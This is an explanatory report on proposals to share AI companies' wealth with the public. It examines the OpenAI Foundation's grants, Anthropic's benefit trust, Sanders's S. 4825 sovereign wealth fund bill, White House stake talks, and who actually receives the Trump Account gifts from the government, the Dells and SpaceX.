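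The foundation's directors choose their own successors. When the restructuring took effect, almost all of them, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the board of the company the foundation was supposed to control.

Before letting the restructuring go ahead, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, required that the foundation keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the company must notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance. These conditions cover control of the company but leave the choice of grants to the foundation.

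### What the foundation has given away

The foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. By early December 2026 it had approved another $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The $1 billion equals about 0.6 percent of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025. American law requires most private foundations to spend roughly 5 percent of their assets each year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation does not count as one. It has good reasons to start slowly. It received its shares only in October 2025, the shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and it had to hire staff to judge applications. OpenAI announced at the restructuring that the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment. At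 the pace of the past eight months, approving that much would take almost 17 years.

The OpenAI Foundation says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) "benefits all of humanity". Its priorities include disease research and protection against the risks of AI. New treatments could reach people in many countries, but somebody would have to make them and sell them at a price those people could afford.

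In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million in community grants to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). The money supports local services, arts and journalism. The foundation chose the recipients but let them spend the money as they saw fit and use any company's AI tools or none. This helps protect against one kind of capture, because a grant that had to be spent on ChatGPT would partly subsidize OpenAI. Even so, the grants average about $307,000 per organization, and no individual is entitled to anything from them. OpenAI has separately proposed a government-run wealth fund, which would not depend on the foundation's choices.

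### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledges

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it added a trust to this structure. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect more directors over time. By the time Anthropic was preparing to go public, the trust could elect a majority of the seven-member board, according to the press report *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Amodei, other founders supervoting shares*.

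The Class T shares carry no right to profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* provides for five trustees, and the company has tried to keep them free of any financial interest in its success. The trustees select directors and advise the company on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks, according to Anthropic's announcement of a new trustee. They have no fund for making grants.

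Any large gifts from Anthropic's success will therefore come mainly from the people who own its shares. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company had promised to match those donations.

As a share of personal wealth, this is far more generous than the illustrative windfall clause, and it doesn't depend on the company earning 1 percent of world output. But it covers only the founders' and employees' shares. Outside investors, who own much of the company, have promised nothing. Amodei's essay also named no recipients or deadline.

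### Who can change the promise, and who can object?

OpenAI changed its promise within about six years. The company and its investors negotiated the end of the cap, and the public, which the cap was meant to benefit, had no part in the decision. The foundation's board can also change its grant priorities at any time within its charitable purpose.

Anthropic's trust has a different weakness, which is that under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement. The extra votes the founders plan to give themselves could help them protect the trust from outside investors who wanted quicker profits, but if the founders turned against it, outsiders would have less power to defend it.

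The founders' personal pledges may be the easiest to change. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish between the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires that has no legal force, and the Founders Pledge, which legally binds entrepreneurs to donate part of what they make from selling their shares. Unless Anthropic's founders have signed something like the Founders Pledge, each of them could give less or later than promised.

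In both cases, a few people choose the recipients. At OpenAI the foundation's board and staff decide together, while at Anthropic each donor can decide separately. Separate donors are harder for one person to influence, and a mistake by one affects only part of the money. But they are less likely to fund anything as large as a payment to every citizen, and a single foundation has to publish its accounts.

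OpenAI's foundation also has a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. Almost all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so if its safety committee delayed a model and the company's value fell by 10 percent, the foundation would lose about $14 billion that it could have given away. Directors who care about curing diseases might hesitate to delay a model for that reason alone. Anthropic's trustees wouldn't lose any money in that situation, but they also wouldn't have any to spend if the company did well.

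State attorneys general have been the most effective objectors so far. OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. They had unusual leverage because the assets already belonged to a charity. Anthropic has never been a charity, so attorneys general have much less power over its trust or its founders' gifts.

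Shareholders can object too. In Delaware, they can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public mission if together they hold 2 percent of the company, or $2 million of its shares if it is listed. They are unlikely to sue to make the company give away more money. Charities that the OpenAI Foundation turns down have no right of appeal, and neither do people who get nothing from its grants.

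## Who would control the money in a public AI wealth fund?

The most detailed American plan, S. 4825, would give a federal commission control of the fund's shares and Congress control of the payments. The bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, would put half the shares of the largest AI companies into a federal fund. Neither the bill nor any of the main rival proposals guarantees anyone a particular sum.

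| Proposal | Funding | Management | Payments to citizens | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's April paper | For policymakers and AI companies to agree | Not specified | Returns "could" go to citizens | Discussion paper |
| S. 4825 | Compulsory transfer of half of each company's shares | Seven-member commission | Congress decides | In a Senate committee |
| OpenAI's 5 percent idea | 5 percent of the shares of each leading American AI developer | A fund modelled on Alaska's | A dividend of unspecified size | Early talks reported in July, no deal announced |
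| White House stakes | Voluntary transfers | A federal fund or children's accounts | Undecided | No details published |
| Anthropic's options | Taxes, or public stakes in AI companies | National governments | Income support or personal accounts | Policy ideas |

None of these proposals explains in any detail how people would enrol or how they could appeal if a payment did not arrive.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

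On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". Fortune (2026) describes it as a 13-page paper meant to start a conversation about superintelligence, or AI that can outperform the smartest humans. One of its ideas is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI brings.

Gardels quotes OpenAI's entire passage on the fund, just a few sentences, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI left politicians and the AI industry to decide together "how to best seed the Fund". The fund could invest for the long term in AI companies and the many other businesses that use AI. Its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens".

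OpenAI did not say how much companies would contribute or whether contributing would be compulsory. It also did not specify who would appoint the managers, who would vote the fund's shares, or what would stop a legislature from spending the returns on something else. The last omission matters most for delivery, since Alaska's lawmakers have cut dividends to about a quarter of what the state's formula would give.

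OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanies the paper. The company offered grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credit for using its models to people whose work builds on the proposals. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses.

*OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that OpenAI's paper is marketing. Salvaggio points out that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California safety bill whose requirements for audits and incident reports were much like those the paper recommends. He concedes that the company may have objected to the details, or to a single state regulating AI. Even so, a company that pays for research on its own proposals has some influence over which versions of a public fund get studied.

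Gardels reports a more specific suggestion from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that companies above a certain size pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value, in shares. If the fund kept all those shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 27 years, whereas S. 4825 would give its fund half immediately.

### How S. 4825 would take half the shares

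Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. The tax could therefore apply to chipmakers and server manufacturers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The company would pay by issuing new shares to the government. To give the government a fraction f of its shares, the company must issue f/(1 − f) new shares for each existing share. If the government were to get half, the company would issue one new share for each existing one. An owner with 10 of the company's 100 shares would then have 10 of 200, or 5 percent. The OpenAI Foundation's holding would likewise fall from about 26 percent to about 13 percent.

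Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for its employees, the fund would receive an equal number for free. This would keep the new shares from reducing the public's half.

The same rule would make raising money by selling shares expensive. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of new shares at a fair price and its total value rises by $10 billion. The fund still owns half, so its holding gains $5 billion, and the existing private owners lose $5 billion. They would agree to the sale only if they expected each new dollar to create more than two dollars of value. AI companies need a lot of money for data centres, so they would probably borrow more or build less.

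The $200 million threshold is also abrupt. A company would owe nothing at $199 million in AI revenue but half its shares at $201 million. A single contract could push a start-up worth $2 billion over the threshold, and it would then owe $1 billion in stock. *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the conservative think tank American Action Forum, predicts that the tax would reach well beyond the industry's leaders.

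Companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet, would have to separate their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days, and the fund would get half of the AI business only. Managers would have a strong incentive to keep the most valuable assets out of that business. The Federal Trade Commission, which would be in charge of the separation, would have to decide whether a search engine that relies on AI is an AI business. That decision could change the size of the fund by hundreds of billions of dollars.

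### Who would run the fund

The president would appoint seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, to an Independent Commission for Democratic AI inside the Treasury. The president would have to choose each one from a list. The Senate majority leader would supply the names for four seats: the chair and the members for labour, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply the names for the vice-chair and the members for fund management and privacy.

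The bill's official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes this as "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress". But the majority leader and the Speaker both lead the party in control of their chamber. They would have to consult senior committee members from both parties about five of the seats, but would not have to accept their suggestions, and they would not have to consult anyone about the chair and vice-chair.

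No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, so a party could not fill every seat with its own members, but it could choose sympathetic independents for the other three. The bill sets no minimum number of names for a list, so a leader could submit one name and in effect make the choice. It also sets no deadline, so a leader who disliked the commission could delay it by not submitting a list.

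The commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The U.S. Supreme Court has weakened such protections since 2020, so a president might be able to dismiss commissioners for other reasons. The terms are not staggered, so if the first seven commissioners took office together, their terms would expire together and one president could replace the whole commission.

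Protections against capture by the companies are stronger. Commissioners and their spouses could own no stake in the AI companies concerned. Nobody who had worked for one in the previous two years could join, and former commissioners could not work for one for five years. The commission would publish its votes at least every three months. It would pay its costs from the fund, so Congress could not underfund it in a yearly budget.

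### What the commission could do with its votes

The fund would receive half of every class of shares. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority. It could usually pass its own proposals too, because some private shareholders don't vote, which would leave the commission with more than half of the votes cast.

Taking half of every class of shares could also disrupt arrangements the companies have made to protect their missions. Anthropic's trust, for example, elects directors through its Class T shares. Read literally, the bill would give the fund half of that class, so the trustees could no longer choose those directors on their own.

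The commission would use its votes to put as many representatives as possible on each company's board. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with the company's financial interests. Shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

That list does not include earning a high return for the public. If the commission had to vote on a plan to replace 50,000 call-centre workers with AI, blocking the plan would protect those workers but reduce the profits available for payments to everyone else. Under the bill, the commissioners could reasonably vote either way, and a citizen who wanted a larger payment would have no grounds for complaint.

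### Is $1,000 a person guaranteed?

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion in shares and that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million people.

But a payment of that size would use the entire 5 percent. According to the summary, the money would go to direct payments "as well as other measures", including health care, education and housing. If Congress spent half the money on those other measures, the payment would be about $510. The commission's running costs would also come out first.

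The disbursement clause is weaker than the summary suggests. It states that amounts equal to 5 percent of the fund's average market value "are authorized to be appropriated" each year. An authorization only permits spending. As with Alaska's dividend, paying out the money normally requires a separate appropriation. Congress could appropriate the full 5 percent, a smaller amount or nothing.

The money Congress appropriated would have to go toward direct payments and a "decent and dignified standard of living", in "such manner as Congress may provide". The clause doesn't set an amount per person, a minimum share for direct payments or a payment date. A future Congress could comply by sending everyone $20 and spending the rest on hospitals. That might be a good use of the money, but it would not be the payment Sanders's office described.

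Alaska's dividend law contains a formula, so residents can calculate how far each year's payment falls short of it, but S. 4825 would provide no figure for such a comparison. The clause also doesn't settle who is eligible. It refers to payments for "the American people" and living standards for everyone "in the United States", so Congress would have to decide whether a foreign student in Ohio or an American citizen living in Mexico qualifies.

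The source of the cash is also unclear. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects company dividends to cover the payments. The proposal's text is a little looser, barring only payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders expects to rely on dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

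For the fund to collect $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in dividends, because private shareholders own the other half. That would be 5 percent of the companies' combined value of $14 trillion. Large American companies typically pay dividends of a little over 1 percent of their value. At 1 percent, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person.

Companies can also return money to investors by buying back their own shares. A fund that never sold its shares would get no cash from a buyback, though it would own a larger percentage of the company. Managers who preferred to pay private shareholders could therefore favour buybacks over dividends, and the fund's directors would have to stop them.

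The payments would also vary with the stock market. If AI shares halved in value, the amount Congress could appropriate would halve too. Alaska smooths its withdrawals by averaging the fund's value over five years. S. 4825 would average over only the year in which the money was due, so Congress would have to pass a budget before anyone knew the final figure.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but anyone who had come to rely on the payments would still lose income.

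One argument for holding only AI shares is that they would act as insurance. If AI replaces many workers, AI companies' profits should rise, so the public would receive more when it needed more. The insurance would fail if the gains from AI went mostly to the companies that use it, or to customers through lower prices. The more diversified fund OpenAI has suggested would do better in that case.

The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, listed one sponsor and no later action as of August. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a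 law as unconstitutional. They would probably argue that it takes private property without compensation.

### The White House and the 5 percent stake

President Donald Trump has talked about public stakes but has not published a plan. In June 2026 he told reporters that Americans could receive pieces of the AI industry and become, in effect, "a partner" in it. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), the stakes would be voluntary and would give the government a direct share in the companies.

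Trump's officials disagreed about who should hold the shares. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, citing the news site Semafor, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting them into Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for American children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. With individual accounts, each child would own shares that Congress would find harder to take back, but adults would get nothing directly. A fund could pay everyone, but it might not make payments at all.

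Trump had already ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a sovereign wealth fund, without mentioning AI. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that "no formal fund exists, and one cannot be created by executive order", as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

The government has bought into individual companies. In August 2025 it acquired a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares at $20.47 each. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The purchase looks like a good investment, but no law gives citizens a direct share of the gain.

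In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* adds that Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's. No other developer had agreed. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably require an act of Congress.

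The 5 percent stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. If the government sold it and divided the money equally, each American would get a one-time payment of about $124. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value a year, each person would get about $6 a year. At the same payout rate, even a 5 percent stake in all the companies in Sanders's $14 trillion estimate would pay each person only about $100 a year.

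The report came six days after OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to win the administration's favour. Altman may also have meant the offer sincerely, since the April paper proposed a public fund before the delay, and CNBC has reported that he first suggested a government stake in early 2025.

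PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had held no talks with the White House about a government stake. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details as of that month, and nobody has announced a deal since.

### Gerstner, Anthropic and Byrne

The technology investor Brad Gerstner, who campaigned for the creation of Trump Accounts, has proposed that companies transfer shares voluntarily. SpaceX's share gifts are also voluntary. This approach avoids a constitutional dispute over compulsory transfers, but it leaves companies in control of the funding. A company could give shares while their price is rising and stop when it needs the money, and nobody would have a claim against it.

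Anthropic has raised several options without committing to one. Sanders's summary quotes its suggestion of "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes could finance a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). He mentioned universal capital accounts as another possibility.

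A recent Anthropic paper also supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments before AI wealth became concentrated. Axios reports that the paper proposes giving priority to people whose jobs are exposed to AI. This makes sense if money is short, but somebody would have to decide whose jobs are exposed, so eligibility for a supposedly universal account would depend on a judgement about need. A translator might qualify easily, while a café owner who relied on a translation company's staff for business might not.

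In Britain, the Labour politician Liam Byrne has proposed a public fund to share AI wealth. Britain could not easily copy S. 4825, because most of the largest AI companies are American. The British government launched a £500 million AI investment fund in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, but its purpose was to support British start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI. Divided among the population, that fund would be about £7 each. Neither Gerstner's proposal nor Byrne's has become law.

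### Would the government go easy on companies it owned?

A government that owns AI shares loses money when a safety rule reduces the companies' profits. Axios gives the example of a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion and give the government a reason to help the company grow. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in the decisions it was making about when the company could release its models.

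Under S. 4825 the amounts would be much larger. A safety rule that reduced the companies' value by 10 percent would cost the fund $700 billion and cut the money available for payments by $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person. Politicians would then have to explain to voters why the rule had reduced their payments. Some state governments faced a similar conflict after borrowing against their tobacco settlements, because repayment depended on people continuing to smoke.

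Salvaggio makes this objection from the left, writing that OpenAI's fund would "enroll every citizen in a generative AI mutual fund" and tie social programs to the industry's success. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. DeHaven, writing from the right, has a similar worry. He does not believe the government could stay neutral if it owned AI companies that it also buys from, taxes, investigates and can prosecute.

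The government already has a financial interest in AI companies' success, though, because it taxes their profits at 21 percent. A 5 percent stake would raise its share of a profitable company's earnings from 21 to about 25 percent, which seems too small an increase to change how it regulates them. A 50 percent stake would raise it to about 60 percent. The conflict of interest is therefore a much stronger objection to Sanders's plan than to Altman's, at least if the size of the stake is what matters.

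Even a small stake could do harm if a company gave it to the government as a favour. If OpenAI gave shares and a competitor did not, officials might treat the competitor worse, or the competitor might feel it had to give shares too. Tom's Hardware reports that the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia have already agreed to give the administration 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. A law requiring the same percentage from every company would reduce this risk, because officials could not bargain over it.

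S. 4825 would bar the commission from using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, which answers part of Zuckerman's concern. But Congress could still use general tax revenue to rescue the company, and it would have more reason to do so if voters' payments depended on the company's survival.

### Would politicians misuse the votes?

American Action Forum mainly fears political interference in AI companies, rather than lenient regulation. It expects government directors to pursue political agendas and other directors to go along for fear of retaliation. Firms that wanted contracts with AI companies might then worry more about their relationship with the White House than about the quality of their products. AI companies could also use their connection to the government to ask for rules that kept out new competitors, one of the four favours on Stigler's list.

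The appointment rules give this fear some basis. If one party held the presidency, the Senate and the House, its leaders would choose every name on every list and could replace the whole commission when the members' terms ended. The required goals are also broad enough to justify almost any vote, since a president's allies could argue that either speeding up or stopping a data centre was good for public safety.

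American Action Forum also objects that one owner would have directors at every competing company. It overstates the law by calling such common ownership generally illegal. Ordinary index funds own shares in rival companies, and the provision the Forum cites, Section 8 of the Clayton Act (an antitrust law), restricts one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing firms, not an investor from owning shares in both. The arrangement is still a practical problem, because S. 4825 forbids the commission to coordinate rivals' behaviour while requiring its directors at all of them to pursue the same goals.

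Sanders answers that private owners already make these decisions and the public has no vote on them. He wants people to be able to "stand up and say no" when a company plans something that would destroy many jobs, and he considers Altman's proposals too weak because they don't give the public this power. A government director would also hear about such a plan in advance, while a regulator might learn of it from the news.

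However, the government can restrict AI companies without owning them. In June 2026 it used export controls against two new Anthropic models, which remained unavailable worldwide for most of the month, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 even though it hadn't given up any shares. Those decisions concerned security, and the government has much less power to stop a company from replacing its customers' workers. Congress could create that power by law, and courts could then review how officials used it. The government could act faster through a boardroom vote, but that vote would be harder to challenge.

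Some critics would rather tax AI companies than have the public hold voting shares in them. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." The government could collect a tax without waiting for dividends, and politicians would get no seats on company boards. But a tax on profits raises nothing from a company that makes none, even if its owners have become extremely rich. Owning shares lets the public gain from a company's growth before it reports a profit, although the shares have to be sold to turn that gain into cash.

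The government could also hold shares that carry no votes. This would remove the danger of political interference, but it would also remove the public's say in the companies, and the government would still have an incentive to regulate them leniently. Sanders would presumably reject this option, but it might suit people who mainly want the income.

Critics on the right also question the comparison with Alaska and Norway. DeHaven points out that those funds invest revenue from resources the governments already owned or controlled, whereas S. 4825 would take shares from private owners. Cameron (2026) similarly argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies differ too much from the industries behind existing funds. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from the books, art, code and conversations of hundreds of millions of people. That is a serious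 argument for some payment, but it does not explain why the amount should be half.

In a July survey, 69 percent of respondents supported forcing AI companies to hand half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). This does not show who people would trust to vote the shares, or whether they would accept better hospitals instead of a payment. The companies could also try to change voters' minds. Sanders told reporters that talks with AI executives are difficult because their companies can spend money against political opponents in elections. If S. 4825 passed, they would also have reason to spend money on the congressional leaders who supplied the names for the commission.

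## Are gifts to Trump Accounts reaching every child?

By early December 2026 nearly every American child had a Trump Account, but only about a quarter of the children eligible for the $1,000 federal deposit had received it. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, has promised a share of its stock to every "active" account without saying which accounts count as active. The pledge is a current test of how the owner of an AI company carries out a universal promise.

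A Trump Account is a type of individual retirement account for a child under 18 who has a Social Security number. Congress created the accounts in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, and they opened for deposits on 4 July 2026. Most of the money must go into low-cost index funds, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. Relatives, friends, employers and charities can contribute.

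The federal government deposits $1,000 only for U.S. citizens born from 2025 through 2028. A child born on 31 December 2024 can have an account but gets no federal money.

### Three steps to $1,000

Before a child gets the $1,000, someone has to create the account, and a parent or guardian has to claim it and request the deposit. Parents could originally create the account and request the deposit together on Form 4547, according to the IRS. Since October 2026 the Treasury has created the accounts, but a parent or guardian still has to complete the other two steps.

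To claim an account, a parent downloads an app, proves their identity and their relationship to the child, checks the child's details and accepts the terms. The Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026), mentions only that parents must claim the account to receive the $1,000. But EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that they must also make a separate election, on Form 4547 or online. A parent who read only the announcement could reasonably think claiming was enough.

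Congress wrote this requirement into the law. As the Treasury Department and IRS describe the law in their proposed rules, the government pays the $1,000 only after an individual makes an election for a child who is their "qualifying child" for tax purposes. That test depends partly on whom the child lives with. An IRS notice warns of penalties for improper elections, which might deter a separated parent who is unsure of the rules. Congress would probably have to change the law before the Treasury could pay every eligible child without hearing from a parent.

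### From sign-up to automatic accounts

Few parents signed up while the program relied on them to open the accounts. In May 2026, *Trump Accounts have a bigger problem than billionaire stock donations* (Huang and Roll, 2026) put enrolment at 6.6 million of about 73 million eligible children, or 9 percent. Two months later, *Trump Accounts draw 6.5 million sign-ups* (Balingit, 2026) reported that the total was still about 6.5 million and that some families who had signed up were waiting for their $1,000.

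On 1 October the Treasury announced that it had used existing records to create more than 60 million accounts. Parents had already opened roughly 10 million (Greene 2026, *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts*) or 8 million (Chase 2026, *Here's how you can claim Trump Account on behalf of your child*). Together, these nearly 70 million accounts cover about 97 percent of the country's roughly 72 million children. Children without a Social Security number are still left out.

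Parents claimed fewer than 1 percent of the new accounts in the first week. In late November they were still activating only about 10,000 a day. After SpaceX announced its gift on 25 November, parents claimed nearly a million accounts over the Thanksgiving weekend, 250,000 of them in one day. On 6 December Brad Gerstner, the investor who campaigned for the accounts, said parents had claimed 3 million in the previous seven days (Tronco 2026, *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts*).

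The number of $1,000 deposits has grown much more slowly than the number of accounts. About 1.7 million children, roughly a quarter of those eligible, had received the money by early December, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate quoted in Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026). But parents had signed up an estimated 1.7 million eligible children by July, before automatic enrolment, according to Cal State LA's *$1.5 Billion Deposited in Child Retirement Accounts* (2026). Creating 60 million accounts therefore seems to have led to few extra deposits in the first two months. Both figures are rough, and the later one may miss many families who claimed after Thanksgiving.

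### How 27 million accounts can hold money while 90 percent of a gift is unclaimed

In late November, Michael Dell, the founder of Dell Technologies, posted that over 90 percent of the $6.25 billion he and his wife Susan had given to Trump Accounts was still unclaimed. Days later, the White House announced that more than 27 million accounts held over $9 billion.

The two statements are compatible because the White House was counting every account with money in it, while Dell was counting the accounts that parents had claimed. The Dells' $250 deposits went into 25 million accounts, whether or not a parent had claimed them. "The money is invested in the S&P 500 and is compounding," Dell wrote in the post, quoted in *Michael Dell put $250 in 25 million kids' Trump accounts* (Hong, 2026).

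The dollar totals fit this explanation. The Dells' $6.25 billion, $1.7 billion in federal deposits and just over $1 billion from friends and family add up to about $9 billion. If more than 90 percent of the Dells' accounts were unclaimed, then parents had not yet claimed at least 22.5 million of the 27 million accounts with money.

An unclaimed deposit stays invested for the child, as Marsden (2026) points out in *Michael Dell Says Over 90% of 25M Trump Accounts He Funded*, but relatives cannot add to it until a parent claims the account. Some children may also turn 18 without knowing that they have an account.

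The Dells' money has reached almost 15 times as many children as the federal deposit, because parents did not have to request it. If two neighbouring families both ignored the program, a six-year-old in one may have $250 invested while a newborn in the other has an empty account. Delay also costs the newborn money. At 7 percent a year, $1,000 deposited at birth grows to about $3,380 by age 18, compared with about $3,160 if deposited a year later.

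### How donors chose the children

Charitable donors can give to all children in a "qualified class", such as everyone born in a certain year or living in a certain state, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025). Each donor therefore decides which children are eligible for their gift.

| Donor | Children covered | Gift per child |
|---|---|---|
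| Federal government | U.S. citizens born 2025–2028, if a parent elects the deposit | $1,000 |
| Michael and Susan Dell | 25 million children born 2016–2024, in ZIP codes where median household income is below $150,000 | $250 |
| Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, and her husband | More than 2 million children aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas | One SpaceX share |
| SpaceX and Elon Musk | Those with "currently active" accounts | Two SpaceX shares, one from each |

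Because the Dells choose children by age and ZIP code, families don't have to prove their income. But their $250 gift misses poor children in rich ZIP codes and reaches rich children in ordinary ones. The ZIP code income limit of $150,000 is far above the national median household income, so it mainly excludes wealthy areas. Primack (2026), in *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly*, therefore overstates how selective the gift is by describing the money as going to some of the country's poorest ZIP codes.

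Shotwell's gift is more selective. According to Fortune (2026), she wrote that it would go to areas with lower average incomes, with "a bit more emphasis" on children near her home in central Texas. The United States has about four million children of each age, so two million shares would reach roughly one in fourteen children aged 11 to 17. A 12-year-old in a middle-income suburb of Cleveland would probably get nothing from the government, the Dells or the Shotwells.

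### "Every kid in America" or every active account?

In October 2026 Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, promised one of his shares in the company to "every kid in America". The pledge announced on 25 November was larger but less clear. SpaceX would give one newly issued share to every "currently active" Trump Account, and Musk would match it with one of his own. CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* reported this as a gift to every American child.

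As of 8 December, SpaceX had not said whether accounts that the Treasury created but no parent has claimed would qualify, or how many accounts it considers active. At the closing price of $127.44 on the day of the announcement, two shares were worth about $255. The total value of the gift would vary greatly under three possible meanings of "active":

| Possible meaning | Number of accounts | Value of two shares each |
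|---|---|---|
| Every account the Treasury or a parent has created | About 70 million | $17.8 billion |
| Every account with money in it | About 27 million | $6.9 billion |
| Accounts parents had opened by early October | About 10 million | $2.5 billion |

Musk urged parents on 6 December to "be sure to claim your child's account", which suggests that claiming matters. But if "currently" in the gift's condition means 25 November, parents who claimed an account because of the announcement may have been too late. SpaceX wrote the condition and will decide what it means, so a child who is left out has no obvious way to appeal.

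SpaceX hopes to start distributing its shares in mid-December. Musk's matching shares will come later, because he has agreed not to sell or transfer his stock until June 2027. He has also promised all American children another share every year but hasn't explained how he would provide it. He held about 6.42 billion shares in June 2026, and giving one to each of 70 million accounts would take about 1 percent of them. Other shareholders bear part of the cost of the company's half of the gift, because the new shares SpaceX is issuing for it dilute their stakes.

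### Shares that families cannot refuse or sell

Families cannot decline donated stock. They must also generally keep it for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first, according to *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026). A child who received a share in December 2026 at age five could not sell it until December 2031. The exceptions are narrow, such as the stock exchange delisting the company, and do not include a worsening financial position.

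Adam Michel of the Cato Institute objects that families can't choose the stock or when to sell it. SpaceX shares fell by 23 percent between early July, when Shotwell announced her gift, and 25 November. Two SpaceX shares would make up about a fifth of a newborn's account with the full federal deposit, about half of an account that otherwise held only the Dells' $250, and all of one that was otherwise empty. Children who receive shares are still better off than those who don't, even if the price falls.

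The holding period helps donors by preventing millions of families from selling at once and driving down the share price. It may also win them public support. According to the Treasury's rules, donors hope families will feel they "have a stake in the fate of the corporation". SpaceX, whose business depends on government contracts and licences, could benefit from having tens of millions of young shareholders.

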